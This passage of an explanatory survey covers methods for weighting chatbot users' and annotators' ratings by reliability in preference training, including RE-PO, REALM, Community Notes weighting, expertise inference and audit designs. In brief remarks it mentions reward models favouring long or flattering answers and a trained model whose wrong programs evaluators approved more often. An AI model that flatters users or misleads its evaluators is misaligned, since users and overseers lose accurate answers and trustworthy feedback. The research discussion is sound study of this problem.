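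Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, apply a similar idea to preference training. They use Crowd-BT's formula, but the language model in training supplies the probability that one answer is better. If p is the model's probability that a rater's choice is correct and η is the rater's reliability, then the updated probability that the choice is correct is

w = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

Suppose the model gives a label a probability p of 30% of being right. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, then w, the updated probability that the label is right, is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or 39%. Ordinary DPO pushes p towards 100% with a force proportional to 1 − p, while RE-PO pushes it towards w with a force proportional to w − p. The first rater's label therefore has about 71% of the force it would have under ordinary DPO, and the second rater's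 has about 13%.

The rater's new reliability is the average of w across all their labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues update it a little after each batch of training data. They prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities match the true preferences. They concede that this condition is idealised, and that a badly misaligned model could give high confidence to incorrect labels.

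On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of a model based on Mistral 7B from 28.5% with ordinary DPO to 35.5%. A model based on Llama 3 8B improved from 40.8% to 44.1%. However, the training data did not identify the raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one person's, and the gains came from doubting individual labels rather than from distinguishing good raters from bad ones. The Mistral gain also depended on the starting value for reliability. A value of 0.9 gave the 35.5%, while the three other values they tried gave about 31%.

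Only one dataset, MultiPref, allowed RE-PO to fit a reliability for each rater, 227 in all. On that dataset, the win rate rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO for Llama, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing who the raters were. Win rates measure what a language-model judge prefers, so the answers may not have become more correct.

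### Reliability on two-way labels

In RE-PO, an unreliable rater reverses the true preference. In the method of Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, an unreliable rater guesses:

P(label) = β × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K

Here K is the number of possible labels and β is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1. Training fits the model and every rater's β together, and works even if each item has only one label.

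Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real labels from crowdworkers, using language models of up to 780 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. One task was to decide whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack. For this task, they widened the differences in skill by using only the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers. When each comment had one label, the 250-million-parameter model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% when training ignored who had given each label. On emotion labels from trained raters who were similar to each other in quality, REALM made almost no difference (62.5% with it, 62.1% without).

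The researchers checked the estimates of β using simulated raters whose accuracy they had chosen. On four sets of questions with at least three options, raters who were right 90% of the time received an average β between 0.81 and 0.99. On PIQA, where each question has two options, such raters received between 0.28 and 0.44. Someone who guesses between two options is right half the time, so the target there should be 0.8 rather than 0.9, but the estimates are still far too low. With two options, a confident model and a rater who guesses often can produce much the same labels as a less confident model and a better rater.

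A thumbs up or down is also a two-way label. REALM still ranked the PIQA raters correctly and trained much better models than the ordinary method, so a developer could use it to tell which users are more reliable. But its estimates would be a poor basis for calculating how much evidence a particular click provides.

### Using agreement to select training pairs

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, return to Dawid and Skene's original approach, in a method they call Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization. Several people compare each pair of answers and choose A, B or a tie. EM infers the true preference and each rater's error rates, and a rater's reliability is their average accuracy across the three possible verdicts. The method drops pairs whose most probable verdict is a tie, and multiplies the DPO loss for each remaining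 pair by

½ × [ tanh(s/λ) + 1 ]

where s measures how far the raters agree, counting reliable raters more, and λ sets how strongly agreement matters. If everyone chooses the same answer, s is 1. If the reliability-weighted votes split evenly, s is 0. With λ set to 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51.

On MultiPref, this raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from the inferred verdicts, which gave 37.5% without the weights. Ties made up 29% of the inferred verdicts, compared with 12% when votes were simply pooled, so part of the gain may come from discarding doubtful pairs.

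Huang and colleagues found a long tail of MultiPref raters with reliabilities below 0.4. They traced these low scores mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so the scores reflected sparse data more than poor skill. The method also improved most results on HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't identify its raters. There, it used each rating's position in the file in place of the rater's identity. This suggests some of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing who gave which rating.

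### Choosing between a stronger and a weaker model

Cai and Li designed their method specifically for users' ratings. They point out that a company can't easily plant test questions among a user's own queries or ask the user to rate the same thing twice. Instead, they propose that the two answers in a side-by-side comparison should come from a stronger and a weaker model. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than a careless one. If μ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model's answers, and η is the user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

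P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

The method needs only the user's choices, not the text of the questions or answers. If μ is 0.98, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model in about 49 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would choose it in about 30, so the two are easy to tell apart. If μ is 0.6, the expected numbers are 30 and 26, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

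A user's choices aren't enough to estimate both μ and η. A fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time if μ is 0.6. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 does the same if μ is 1.0, because ½ + 0.2 × ½ is also 0.6. No number of ratings would distinguish these two cases. Cai and Li therefore estimate μ separately, by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons. For most of their analysis, they also assume that μ is the same for every user, so someone who mostly asks questions on which the two models are equally good will appear inattentive however carefully they choose.

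Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They then used DPO to train a model on choices from only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. When μ was 0.98, the trained model beat the original 64% of the time, compared with 58% without this filter. When both answers came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5, the rate was 59% with or without the filter. Companies would therefore have to show some users weaker answers to learn how attentive they are.

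Even a perfect estimate of η would measure agreement with the population, not knowledge. Most people might prefer the stronger model's long, confident replies about medicines, while a pharmacist notices that the weaker model's replies are correct just as often and chooses each model half the time. The pharmacist's estimated attentiveness would then be zero, the same as that of someone who clicks without reading.

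### Too few ratings

These methods work best when many people rate the same items and each person rates many of them. Deployment feedback rarely meets these conditions. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one user, so only that user can rate it, and most users leave few ratings. Cai and Li's simulated users each made 50 choices. At the rate of Meta's Love reactions, about one per thousand messages, a user would have to receive 50,000 messages to leave that many.

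Using a model's predictions as a second opinion solves the problem of having only one rating per answer, but not the problem of having few ratings per user. Even gold labels would not help much with the second problem. A user who judges 60% of answers correctly has a one-in-six chance of judging at least eight out of ten correctly, and so of seeming much more reliable than they are. Khetan and colleagues also assume that raters receive items at random. But users rate answers to their own questions, so a low reliability score may only mean that a user asks hard questions.

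Differences between raters seem to be real and stable, but it takes hundreds of ratings to measure them well. The evidence comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and others rate how helpful the notes are. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, analysed 45 million ratings from about 412,000 people. They split each person's ratings randomly into two halves and measured in each half how closely the ratings followed the estimated quality of the notes. The correlation between the two halves was 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings and 0.89 for people with more than 500. On average, each person gave about 109 ratings and each note received about 123.

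When a user has few ratings, a developer can pull the estimate of that user's reliability towards the average, as Pullin and colleagues' software can do. This prevents absurd results, such as treating someone as infallible after three correct ratings. But it gives nearly everyone almost the same weight, so the developer gains little over counting all ratings equally.

### The lone expert

More ratings would not correct errors that raters share. Suppose five people rate ten answers about phone security. Four of the answers wrongly recommend a VPN to remove spyware, and four of the five raters believe this advice. Everyone judges the other six answers correctly.

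| Answers | Number | Four raters | Fifth rater | Majority verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3 | up | up | right | right |
| Wrong answers on other points | 3 | down | down | wrong | wrong |
| Wrong answers about VPNs | 4 | up | down | right | wrong |

The fifth rater approves every right answer and no wrong ones, so their true competence is 1. The other four also approve every right answer, but they approve four of the seven wrong ones, so each has a true competence of 0.43. If EM starts from the majority verdicts, it swaps these figures. It gives the four raters a competence of 1 because they always agree with the majority. It gives the fifth 0.43 because that rater appears to have rejected four of seven right answers.

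The next round changes nothing, because the four other raters now seem infallible. Ratings of more answers like these would only confirm the result. Weighting by estimated competence makes matters worse, because it cuts the expert's share of the vote from 20% under equal weights to less than 10%.

Ghiasvand and colleagues found a similar failure in simulations with one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were each right 10% of the time. On a set of four-option science questions, a model trained on labels inferred by Dawid and Skene's method was right 19.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Ordinary training on all the labels gave 44.9%, and REALM gave 56.6%.

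REALM's results on PIQA are more surprising. Because PIQA has only two options, two raters who are each wrong 90% of the time mostly make the same mistakes. Ordinary training taught the largest model those mistakes, and its accuracy fell to 26.3%. With REALM it reached 76.5%, almost as high as with the true labels (77.8%). The labels alone can't explain this, since they are at least as consistent with two good raters and one bad one. The model was probably accurate enough at the start to agree more often with the good rater, and training then built on that advantage.

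A model's own knowledge can therefore increase the weight given to a lone expert's rating, but it can also reduce it. Suppose the model has learned the misconception about VPNs and gives the expert's correction only a 5% chance of being right. Under RE-PO, even if the expert's reliability is 0.9, w is only 32%, so the correction has less than a third of the force it would have in ordinary DPO. The expert's estimated reliability then falls as well. The method discounts corrections most when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a developer most needs them.

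### Asking what others will say

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find the right answer when most people are wrong. They ask each person for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect many people to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

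This could help the fifth rater. Suppose the four who believe in VPNs predict that 95% of people will approve the advice, and the expert, who knows how common the mistake is, predicts 80%. The average prediction is 92% approval and 8% disapproval. Actual disapproval is higher, at 20%, so the method picks the expert's verdict. The result depends on those predictions. If the four had expected only 70% approval, the average prediction would have been 72%, and the actual 80% would have made the misconception surprisingly popular.

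The method also needs several people to rate the same answer, so it can't work on a private answer with a single thumbs-up. It requires an extra question too, which few users would bother to answer. A developer could have a panel rate a sample of answers this way, then use the resulting verdicts to score the panel's members.

### Weighting raters in Community Notes

Community Notes deals with one particular kind of shared error. People on the same political side may all approve a bad note because it suits them. The standard algorithm models person i's rating of note j as

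rating = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢδⱼ + error

Here μ is the average rating, αᵢ is how generous the person is, βⱼ is the note's quality, and γᵢδⱼ is the effect of their political agreement with the note. A note gets a high quality score only if people who usually disagree support it. After removing the political effect, the algorithm gives everyone's rating equal weight. Goyal and colleagues propose replacing βⱼ with ρᵢβⱼ, where ρᵢ is how strongly the person's ratings respond to quality, but X's system does not use this change.

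They first considered a standard statistical technique that gives more weight to people whose ratings the model predicts well. But this would have given too much weight to strong partisans and people who mark every note as helpful, because their ratings are very predictable. The same would apply to a chatbot user who gives every answer a thumbs-up.

With the method Goyal and colleagues proposed, a typical person's weight stayed close to 1, while the bottom 1% had weights below 0.48. The method matched the standard algorithm's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. But the researchers had no gold labels for the real notes, so they measured accuracy by how close each method's early scores came to its own later ones. A method that quickly settled on a wrong score would also do well on this test. In simulations where they knew each note's true quality, the new method was more accurate, especially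 when many raters were bad. The bad raters voted by party, at random or always the same way, and none shared a factual misconception with the good raters.

A developer could try something similar with chatbot ratings, for instance by separating out a user's taste for long or flattering answers before estimating how well they judge correctness. This would only remove errors on which users with different tastes disagree. If users of every taste believe that a VPN removes spyware, answers that repeat this error will still be scored as high quality.

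Goyal and colleagues consider an expert who notices a flaw that most raters miss. They argue that the expert's weight will rise if later ratings support the expert's view. This can happen on X, because a note stays public and the facts may spread. But a chatbot's answer to one person usually gets no later ratings that could support the expert.

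## Estimating whether a rater could judge a particular answer

A developer needs to estimate competence for each rating, not just for each person, because the same person can judge some subjects better than others. Suppose a cardiologist rates chatbot answers about heart drugs and inheritance tax equally often, and their competence is 0.8 on the first subject and 0 on the second. A single score for the cardiologist would be about 0.4. A developer who used it would trust the cardiologist's ratings of tax advice too much and of medical advice too little.

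### The expertise problem

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave this difficulty its name. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the difference between two scores by β, the rater's reliability:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

They instead let β depend on the pair of answers as well as the rater. A cardiologist might have a β of 3 for two answers about heart drugs and 0.2 for two answers about tax. If A's score is higher by 1, the cardiologist would choose A 95% of the time for the heart drug answers and 55% of the time for the tax answers.

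Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Four simulated teachers compared short clips of behaviour, and each was most reliable in a different range of situations. When the learning algorithm sent each comparison to a random teacher, its average final score was 396 on the pole task and 259 on the walking task. When it sent each comparison to the most reliable teacher for that comparison, the scores were 756 and 890. The gain on the walking task is clear, but the pole scores varied so much over five runs that the gain there is less certain.

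For some comparisons no teacher was reliable, because the two clips came from different ranges. Choosing pairs of similar clips made this rarer. It also raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole score to 580. Chatbot answers can have the same problem. If an answer covers both a heart drug and whether its cost is tax-deductible, neither a cardiologist nor an accountant may be able to judge all of it.

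The algorithm used every teacher's true β for every comparison, so the experiment measured how much accurate estimates would help. It did not test how to obtain them, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody can directly observe β for real people.

### Choosing whom to ask

Active teacher selection is a method for deciding when to ask for feedback and from whom. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that at each step either acts on what it has learned or pays a teacher to compare two items. Each teacher has a price and a single β for all questions, so the method would treat the cardiologist as equally reliable on heart drugs and tax. The algorithm in an earlier paper, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), looked only one question ahead, while the newer one plans several steps ahead.

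In the first test, a simulated system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were more relevant. One professor answered at random, one was barely better than random, and one was almost always right. The algorithm earned more when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. With a random professor, it usually failed to find the best conference. It also beat simpler algorithms that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, but those relied on the professor who was barely better than random, so they were not very hard to beat.

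The second experiment was a simulated vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were three ways of detecting COVID-19: a symptom survey costing about $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. The algorithm identified the best vaccine while paying for few tests. Both experiments support choosing among sources of differing quality, but neither involved human raters.

A less reliable teacher can be more informative. A teacher with a β of 0.5 picks the better item 82% of the time when the scores differ by 3, and 62% when they differ by 1. An almost perfect teacher picks it nearly every time in both cases, so their choices show which item is better but not by how much. This is a reason to keep some imperfect raters, as long as their mistakes are random.

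Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate β. If a teacher picks the worse of two items a fraction P of the time, β is proportional to ln(1/P − 1). The logarithm is 2.2 for a teacher who errs 10% of the time and 0.4 for one who errs 40% of the time. This method requires every teacher to judge the same pair and someone to know which item is better, but chatbot users nearly always rate different answers.

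A chatbot's answer is rated by the person who asked the question, so a developer can't choose the rater. It could send some ratings to a paid expert, but for the rest it has to rely on traces the user leaves. Most studies of these traces measure whether people know the subject, read the answer or try to check it, not whether they approve right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Expertise inferred from the conversation

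In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo read the user's side of 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and assign each user one of five levels of expertise. It labelled 63.9% of the users novices and 1.6% experts.

To check the labels, three of the researchers each classified 50 conversations. They used only three levels because they found five too hard to tell apart, and they agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. Since most users were at the lowest levels, a classifier that called everyone a beginner might have done about as well. The researchers also judged from the same text as the model, and nobody tested what the users knew. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions listed vague or general questions as a sign of a novice, but an expert in a hurry may ask them too.

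Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025), in *RecQuest*, tested people's knowledge. The 515 participants took a quiz in which they judged 30 statements about a type of product, such as laptops or running shoes, and then talked to a shopping assistant about that product. The researchers classed roughly the bottom fifth on the quiz as novices and the top fifth as experts. They then had several language models classify each person's level from the conversation, and the models were right between 21% and 52% of the time. About 60% of people were in the middle group, so always guessing "intermediate" would probably have been more accurate.

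On average, the experts mentioned 9.0 technical features per conversation, compared with 6.8 for novices, and their messages were 17 words long instead of 14. Differences this small don't help much in classifying an individual, since some novices say more than some experts.

A single question contains even less information. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) had GPT-4o estimate a user's level of expertise from the same question five times. Agreement among the estimates was only 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also point out that anyone can look like an expert by pasting in a question full of jargon.

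Their solution is for the chatbot to ask a question or two about what the user knows. In tests with people, this identified the correct level out of five 56–77% of the time. However, the participants were acting out a level the researchers had assigned, using a list of concepts someone at that level should know. Real novices may be harder to recognise, especially if they think they understand the subject.

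Other methods depend even more on how expert someone sounds. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (2025) includes instructions for a model to estimate expertise from signs such as fluency, metaphors and expressions of goodwill. A confident writer with a misconception could score well on all three.

In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise for each question on a five-level scale. GPT-4.1 then estimated these ratings from typing speed, pauses and corrections as well as the text.

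| Evidence used | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Text and typing | 0.40 |
| Text only | 0.49 |
| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Classifier modelled on Palta and colleagues' method | 1.31 |

The students rated themselves as novices on about half the questions, so guessing "novice" every time would give an average error of about 0.95. The classifier modelled on Palta and colleagues' method had a larger average error. This is another reason to doubt labels based only on conversation logs, although the students' self-ratings may also have been wrong.

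Combining the text of a question with how the student typed it corrected some mistakes. An expert who asked the chatbot for all its information on two scheduling methods looked like a novice from the text alone, and a beginner who typed fluently about spectroscopy looked proficient from the typing alone. But GPT-4.1 also had ten of each student's other questions, with the student's own ratings, and it did worse when the examples came from other people. Much of its accuracy may therefore have come from examples of how each student usually rated themselves.

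### What users report about themselves

A developer could ask users how much they know, but their answers may be a poor guide. In Kostric and colleagues' study, people's ratings of their own expertise were only weakly related to their quiz scores, and some self-described experts did badly. Self-described experts also found the right product less often than self-described novices (36.4% against 44.4%). Kostric and colleagues see this as evidence of overconfidence, but with groups of this size the difference could be chance. Chance could also explain why people who did best on the quiz found the right product more often than those who did worst (40.4% against 35.9%).

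An "I can't tell" button beside the thumbs would let raters report that they can't judge a particular answer, which may happen even when they know the subject well. Kostric and colleagues offered a similar option, "I don't know", for each statement in their quiz. On a chatbot, the button could remove some ratings by people who realise they are guessing. It would not catch people who are confidently wrong, such as a user who believes that a VPN removes spyware.

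Users could also say how strongly they prefer an answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten of the people who compared pairs of answers judged the same pairs again three days later, and they chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices of "slightly better" were less consistent than "much better", so the researchers used only the latter to test their models. A choice that someone would reverse three days later is weak evidence, but someone who repeats a choice may still be wrong.

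### Reading time

Someone who votes before they could have read an answer can't have judged it properly. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this to filter votes on chatbots that AI agents had trained. They counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and excluded everyone whose votes mostly failed this test. This and some further filtering left 1,291 of 1,685 votes in the first round and 1,319 of 1,444 in the second.

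They also planted some off-topic answers to see whether voters were paying attention. In the first round, voters passed this check 100 times out of 102, but the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Longer answers may often have been better, but careful readers can also mistake length for quality. Many visitors asked their own questions, which had no answer key, so the votes can't show how much the filter improved accuracy.

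Reading time may also indicate how close a decision was. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds on psychological research in which people decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a visual task in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The effect was much weaker among annotators rating text for *ResponseRank* (2025), where the typical correlation between an annotator's response time and the strength of preference was −0.08.

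Even a strong correlation would not make reading time a measure of competence. A pharmacist may reject a dangerous dose in two seconds, and a careless user may approve it just as quickly. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but approved more of the wrong ones. Reading time is therefore more useful for excluding impossible judgements than for identifying good ones.

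### Signs of checking

A developer can record whether a user ran the code or opened a source before rating the answer. But few people open sources, so source clicks would leave most ratings unclassified. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which the click rate on ChatGPT's references was about 12% and no chatbot's rate reached 25%, though satisfaction was high.

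*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mostly on their habits, and that those who trusted chatbots checked less. People who knew more about chatbots did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Checking a source requires evaluating it as well as opening it, and they may have been better at evaluating what they found.

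*Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and a chatbot, found no significant correlation between trying to verify an answer and getting the question right. This is not very surprising, because the most common form of verification was deciding whether the information felt trustworthy. A developer could at least use its records to tell users who did only that from users who opened another page.

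Running code is probably a better sign, since the output can reveal a mistake without the user looking for it. But most people who tried out programs on BigCodeArena spent no more than 30 seconds on them, and a record that the code ran would not show whether they tested a difficult case. A user who doesn't check may also still be able to judge the answer. For example, a pharmacist who already knows the right dose doesn't need to open a source.

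### Known answers and stand-in judges

A person's past ratings of similar answers that have gold labels are more direct evidence of competence. Methods for paid annotators can allow for differences between subjects, and one version of REALM fits a matrix of each rater's skill at each task. But most users leave too few ratings for a reliable estimate even with gold labels, and dividing those ratings by subject leaves even fewer for each estimate.

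A developer could use a language model to simulate a rater with the user's estimated level of expertise. A real user sees only one version of an answer, right or wrong, but the developer could test the simulated rater on both. If it approved a correct dose and a dangerous one equally often, a thumbs-up from a similar user would probably be weak evidence that the answer was correct.

Using a model as a stand-in for the rater only works if it makes the same mistakes as people. Cao and Huang simulated users by giving a model a map of the knowledge needed to understand a question and hiding more of the map when simulating novices than experts. But the model may still contain the hidden knowledge. The small models that Zhu and colleagues used as raters agreed only moderately with students.

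*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a way to compare a model with non-experts by measuring which agrees more closely with an expert. It was designed to decide whether a model can replace human annotators. The goal is different when a model stands in for lay raters, because a model that agrees with the expert much more than they do would overestimate how well they can judge.

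### Auditing a sample of ratings

The way to find out how much any of these signals is worth is to compare it with gold labels on real users' ratings. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of ratings from each subject, and record the signals that came with each rating.
2. Have experts judge whether the answers are right without seeing the users' ratings. Use at least two experts per answer, and set aside answers on which they can't agree.
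3. For each subject and signal, calculate how often users approved right answers and how often they approved wrong ones.
4. Where there are few ratings, pull the two rates towards the average for the subject.
5. Test the estimates on people whose ratings played no part in steps 3 and 4.

The table shows invented results for 2,000 rated answers about medicines, where the signal is whether the user opened a cited source.

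| | Opened a source | Did not open a source |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 300 | 1,300 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 300 |
| Approval of right answers | 90% | 85% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 40% | 75% |
| Competence | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance answer is right after thumbs-up | 87% | 83% |
| Chance answer is right after thumbs-down | 33% | 72% |

Users who open a source are much better at judging answers than users who don't, but a thumbs-up means almost the same thing from either group because most answers are right. Whether the user opened a source matters much more for a thumbs-down. The answer is probably wrong if they did and probably right if they didn't.

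Finally, the developer would have experts label answers rated by new users, whose ratings weren't used to make the estimates, and check whether the predicted chances match the results. For instance, about a third of the answers rejected by users who open the sources should turn out to be right. If 60% are right, the estimate of those users' reliability is too high. Keeping each person's ratings out of the test if they were used for the estimates matters because some people leave many ratings, and their habits could otherwise make the estimates look more accurate than they are.

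As well as checking calibration, the developer should test whether knowing the signal predicts correctness better than knowing only the subject and the rating. In this sample, 80% of the answers are right, so a method that gave every answer an 80% chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling ratings apart.

The audit would be expensive. With 100 wrong answers in a group, the approval rate for wrong answers has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If only 5% of answers are wrong, experts would need to review about 2,000 to find those 100. With 20 subjects and two groups in each, that is about 80,000 reviews. A developer could reduce the number by oversampling answers that are likely to be wrong and correcting for this in the calculation, or by using broader subjects. But broader subjects bring back the original problem, since "medicine" includes both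 heart drugs and skin creams.

### Newer models and users' privacy

The estimates go out of date as models improve. Suppose users who open sources still approve right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, but the share of wrong answers they see falls from 25% to 5%. The chance that an answer they reject is right then rises from 33% to 76%. They may also judge less accurately if the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A developer would need a new audit after any major change to the model.

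Better estimates also require more personal data. A record of someone's accuracy by subject would reveal what they ask about, which might include an illness or a debt. Park and colleagues warn that typing patterns could help identify people, and that motor impairments or an unfamiliar keyboard could distort the estimates. They suggest processing such data on the user's device.

Some methods need no long-term profile of the rater. Palta and colleagues classified anonymised conversations that they could not trace to individual users. Anthropic's practice of separating feedback from user IDs would rule out a personal history of ratings, but not necessarily the use of signals from the rated conversation. For the audit, the developer needs to tell users apart only while splitting them into groups for fitting and testing. It could then delete the identifiers and keep only the subject, the signals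 and the rating.

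## Turning competence estimates into training weights

Once a developer has estimated how well each rater could judge an answer, they need a rule for using that estimate in training. Some rules only make a weak rater's choice count for less. Others change what the model infers from that choice, which can help or hurt depending on why the rater was wrong.

An earlier example helps compare the rules. Half the raters can check the answers, and they choose the right answer over a better-written wrong one 95% of the time. The other half choose the right answer 30% of the time. The right answer scores 2.9 points higher than the wrong one when only the checkers' choices are used, but only 0.5 points higher when everyone's are.

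### Cut-offs and multipliers

The simplest rule is a hard cut-off, which keeps the ratings of people above some level of competence and drops the rest. Cai and Li filter users by attentiveness in this way. Their method can assume either that users fall into two types, casual and attentive, or that attentiveness varies continuously. A cut-off suits the first case better. In the second, two users on either side of the threshold may be almost equally attentive, but only one user's ratings count. A cut-off also discards other information in the dropped ratings, such as whether the user liked the tone.

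A multiplier is more gradual. Training normally adds up a loss for each rating, which measures how badly the model predicted it, and a multiplier scales that loss:

total loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …

A rating with a weight of 0.1 counts as a tenth of a rating. If the raters in the example who can't check the answer get this weight, the weighted share of choices for the right answer is 89%, and that answer's lead in score rises from 0.5 to 2.1. RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, also gives labels soft weights.

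A developer can set multipliers without estimating anyone's competence. *DORM* (2025) starts with weights based on a model's uncertainty and on disagreement between predictions, then adjusts them to improve the reward model's results on a separate validation set. With 50,000 examples, this produced a reward model that was 90.5% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test, matching models trained on far more data. The method should favour ratings that help to predict correctness if experts labelled the validation set for correctness, but ratings that help to predict what users like if ordinary users labelled it.

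A rating's multiplier matters only relative to the multipliers on other ratings. If everyone who rated a certain kind of answer gets a weight of 0.1, the loss on those answers is ten times smaller, but the same scores minimise it. This is a serious limitation for deployment feedback, because people rate answers to their own questions, and those who ask a difficult question are often the least able to check the reply.

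### A temperature for each rater

A developer can also put reliability inside the Bradley-Terry formula, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman did by multiplying the difference between two scores by the rater's reliability, β. A rater with a high temperature, defined as 1/β, chooses almost at random, even when one answer has a much higher score. The data determine only how reliable raters are relative to one another, because doubling every β and halving every difference in score would predict the same choices. The developer therefore has to fix the scale, for instance by setting the most reliable rater's β to 1.

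A low β weakens a rater's influence, but it also changes what their choices mean. The table shows the right answer's lead in the example when the checkers' weight and β are both 1 and the other raters have the values shown.

| Rule for raters who can't check | Lead of the right answer if both groups rate | Lead if only raters who can't check rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as everyone else | 0.5 | −0.8 |
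| Hard cut-off | 2.9 | No ratings left |
| Multiplier of 0.1 | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| β of 0.1 | 2.5 | −8.5 |

When both groups rate, the low β works slightly better than the multiplier, but when only the raters who can't check are left, it makes their shared error ten times larger. The formula assumes that someone with a β of 0.1 chooses almost at random, so if 70% of such people choose the wrong answer, it gives that answer a much higher score. Real training would probably inflate the error less, since a reward model also learns from similar questions that other people rated. Still, a temperature is designed for random errors, and it can be worse than doing nothing when the errors are shared.

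### Reliability-aware preference learning

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, is the published proposal closest to weighting by competence. It starts from the claim that reward models often overvalue an answer's length or its agreement with the user and undervalue its correctness. It attributes much of this to annotators who can't judge the answers accurately because of knowledge gaps, limited resources or cognitive biases.

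The paper lists three existing remedies but describes them as unlikely to be practical on a large scale: asking annotators only easy questions, giving them an AI assistant, and relying mostly on feedback from AI. The first is impossible with deployment feedback because users choose the questions. The paper instead adjusts the Bradley-Terry model to account for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences. Developers could use this adjustment with either a reward model or DPO. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, it produced preference models that gave more weight to factuality than those produced by existing methods.

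Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan published a later version in 2025 as *Reliability-aware preference learning for LLM reward models*. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), the method estimates the reliability of each judgement, rather than of each person, and uses the estimates to weight the reward model's training. Estimating reliability per judgement suits raters like the cardiologist, who can judge answers about heart drugs but not about tax.

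The table above suggests why such an adjustment could make a reward model value facts more. The two groups of raters could also be the same people answering easy and difficult questions. They notice the error on easy questions and choose the right answer, but on difficult ones they choose the answer that reads better. Ordinary training averages the two, so the reward model learns to give correctness only a little weight. If the difficult comparisons count for less, the model learns a weight closer to the one people give correctness when they can recognize it.

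Reliability in this approach means agreement with the annotator's own true preferences, which differs slightly from rater competence. A user who approves a wrong dose believing it is right would be unreliable, since they would presumably have preferred the correct dose, but a user who recognises flattery and enjoys it would be perfectly reliable. The method should therefore reduce errors that users make because they can't check the answer, but it would not correct for users who like being flattered.

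The result about factuality is encouraging, but a reward model that gives weight to factuality still has to identify which answers are factual. The method also has the most room to help in a test where annotators are likely to be unreliable. With ordinary chatbot users, its benefit would depend largely on whether a developer could estimate reliability well enough from the weak signals users leave.

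Hosseini and colleagues describe a method by Czempin, Freedman and others (2025) that tries to learn reliability and the reward model together, with β depending on both the annotator and the situation. The method uses a set of trusted labels to decide which version of the trained model to keep. Without such labels, it is hard to see how a developer would know whether the estimates had improved the model or only made it more consistent with its raters' mistakes.

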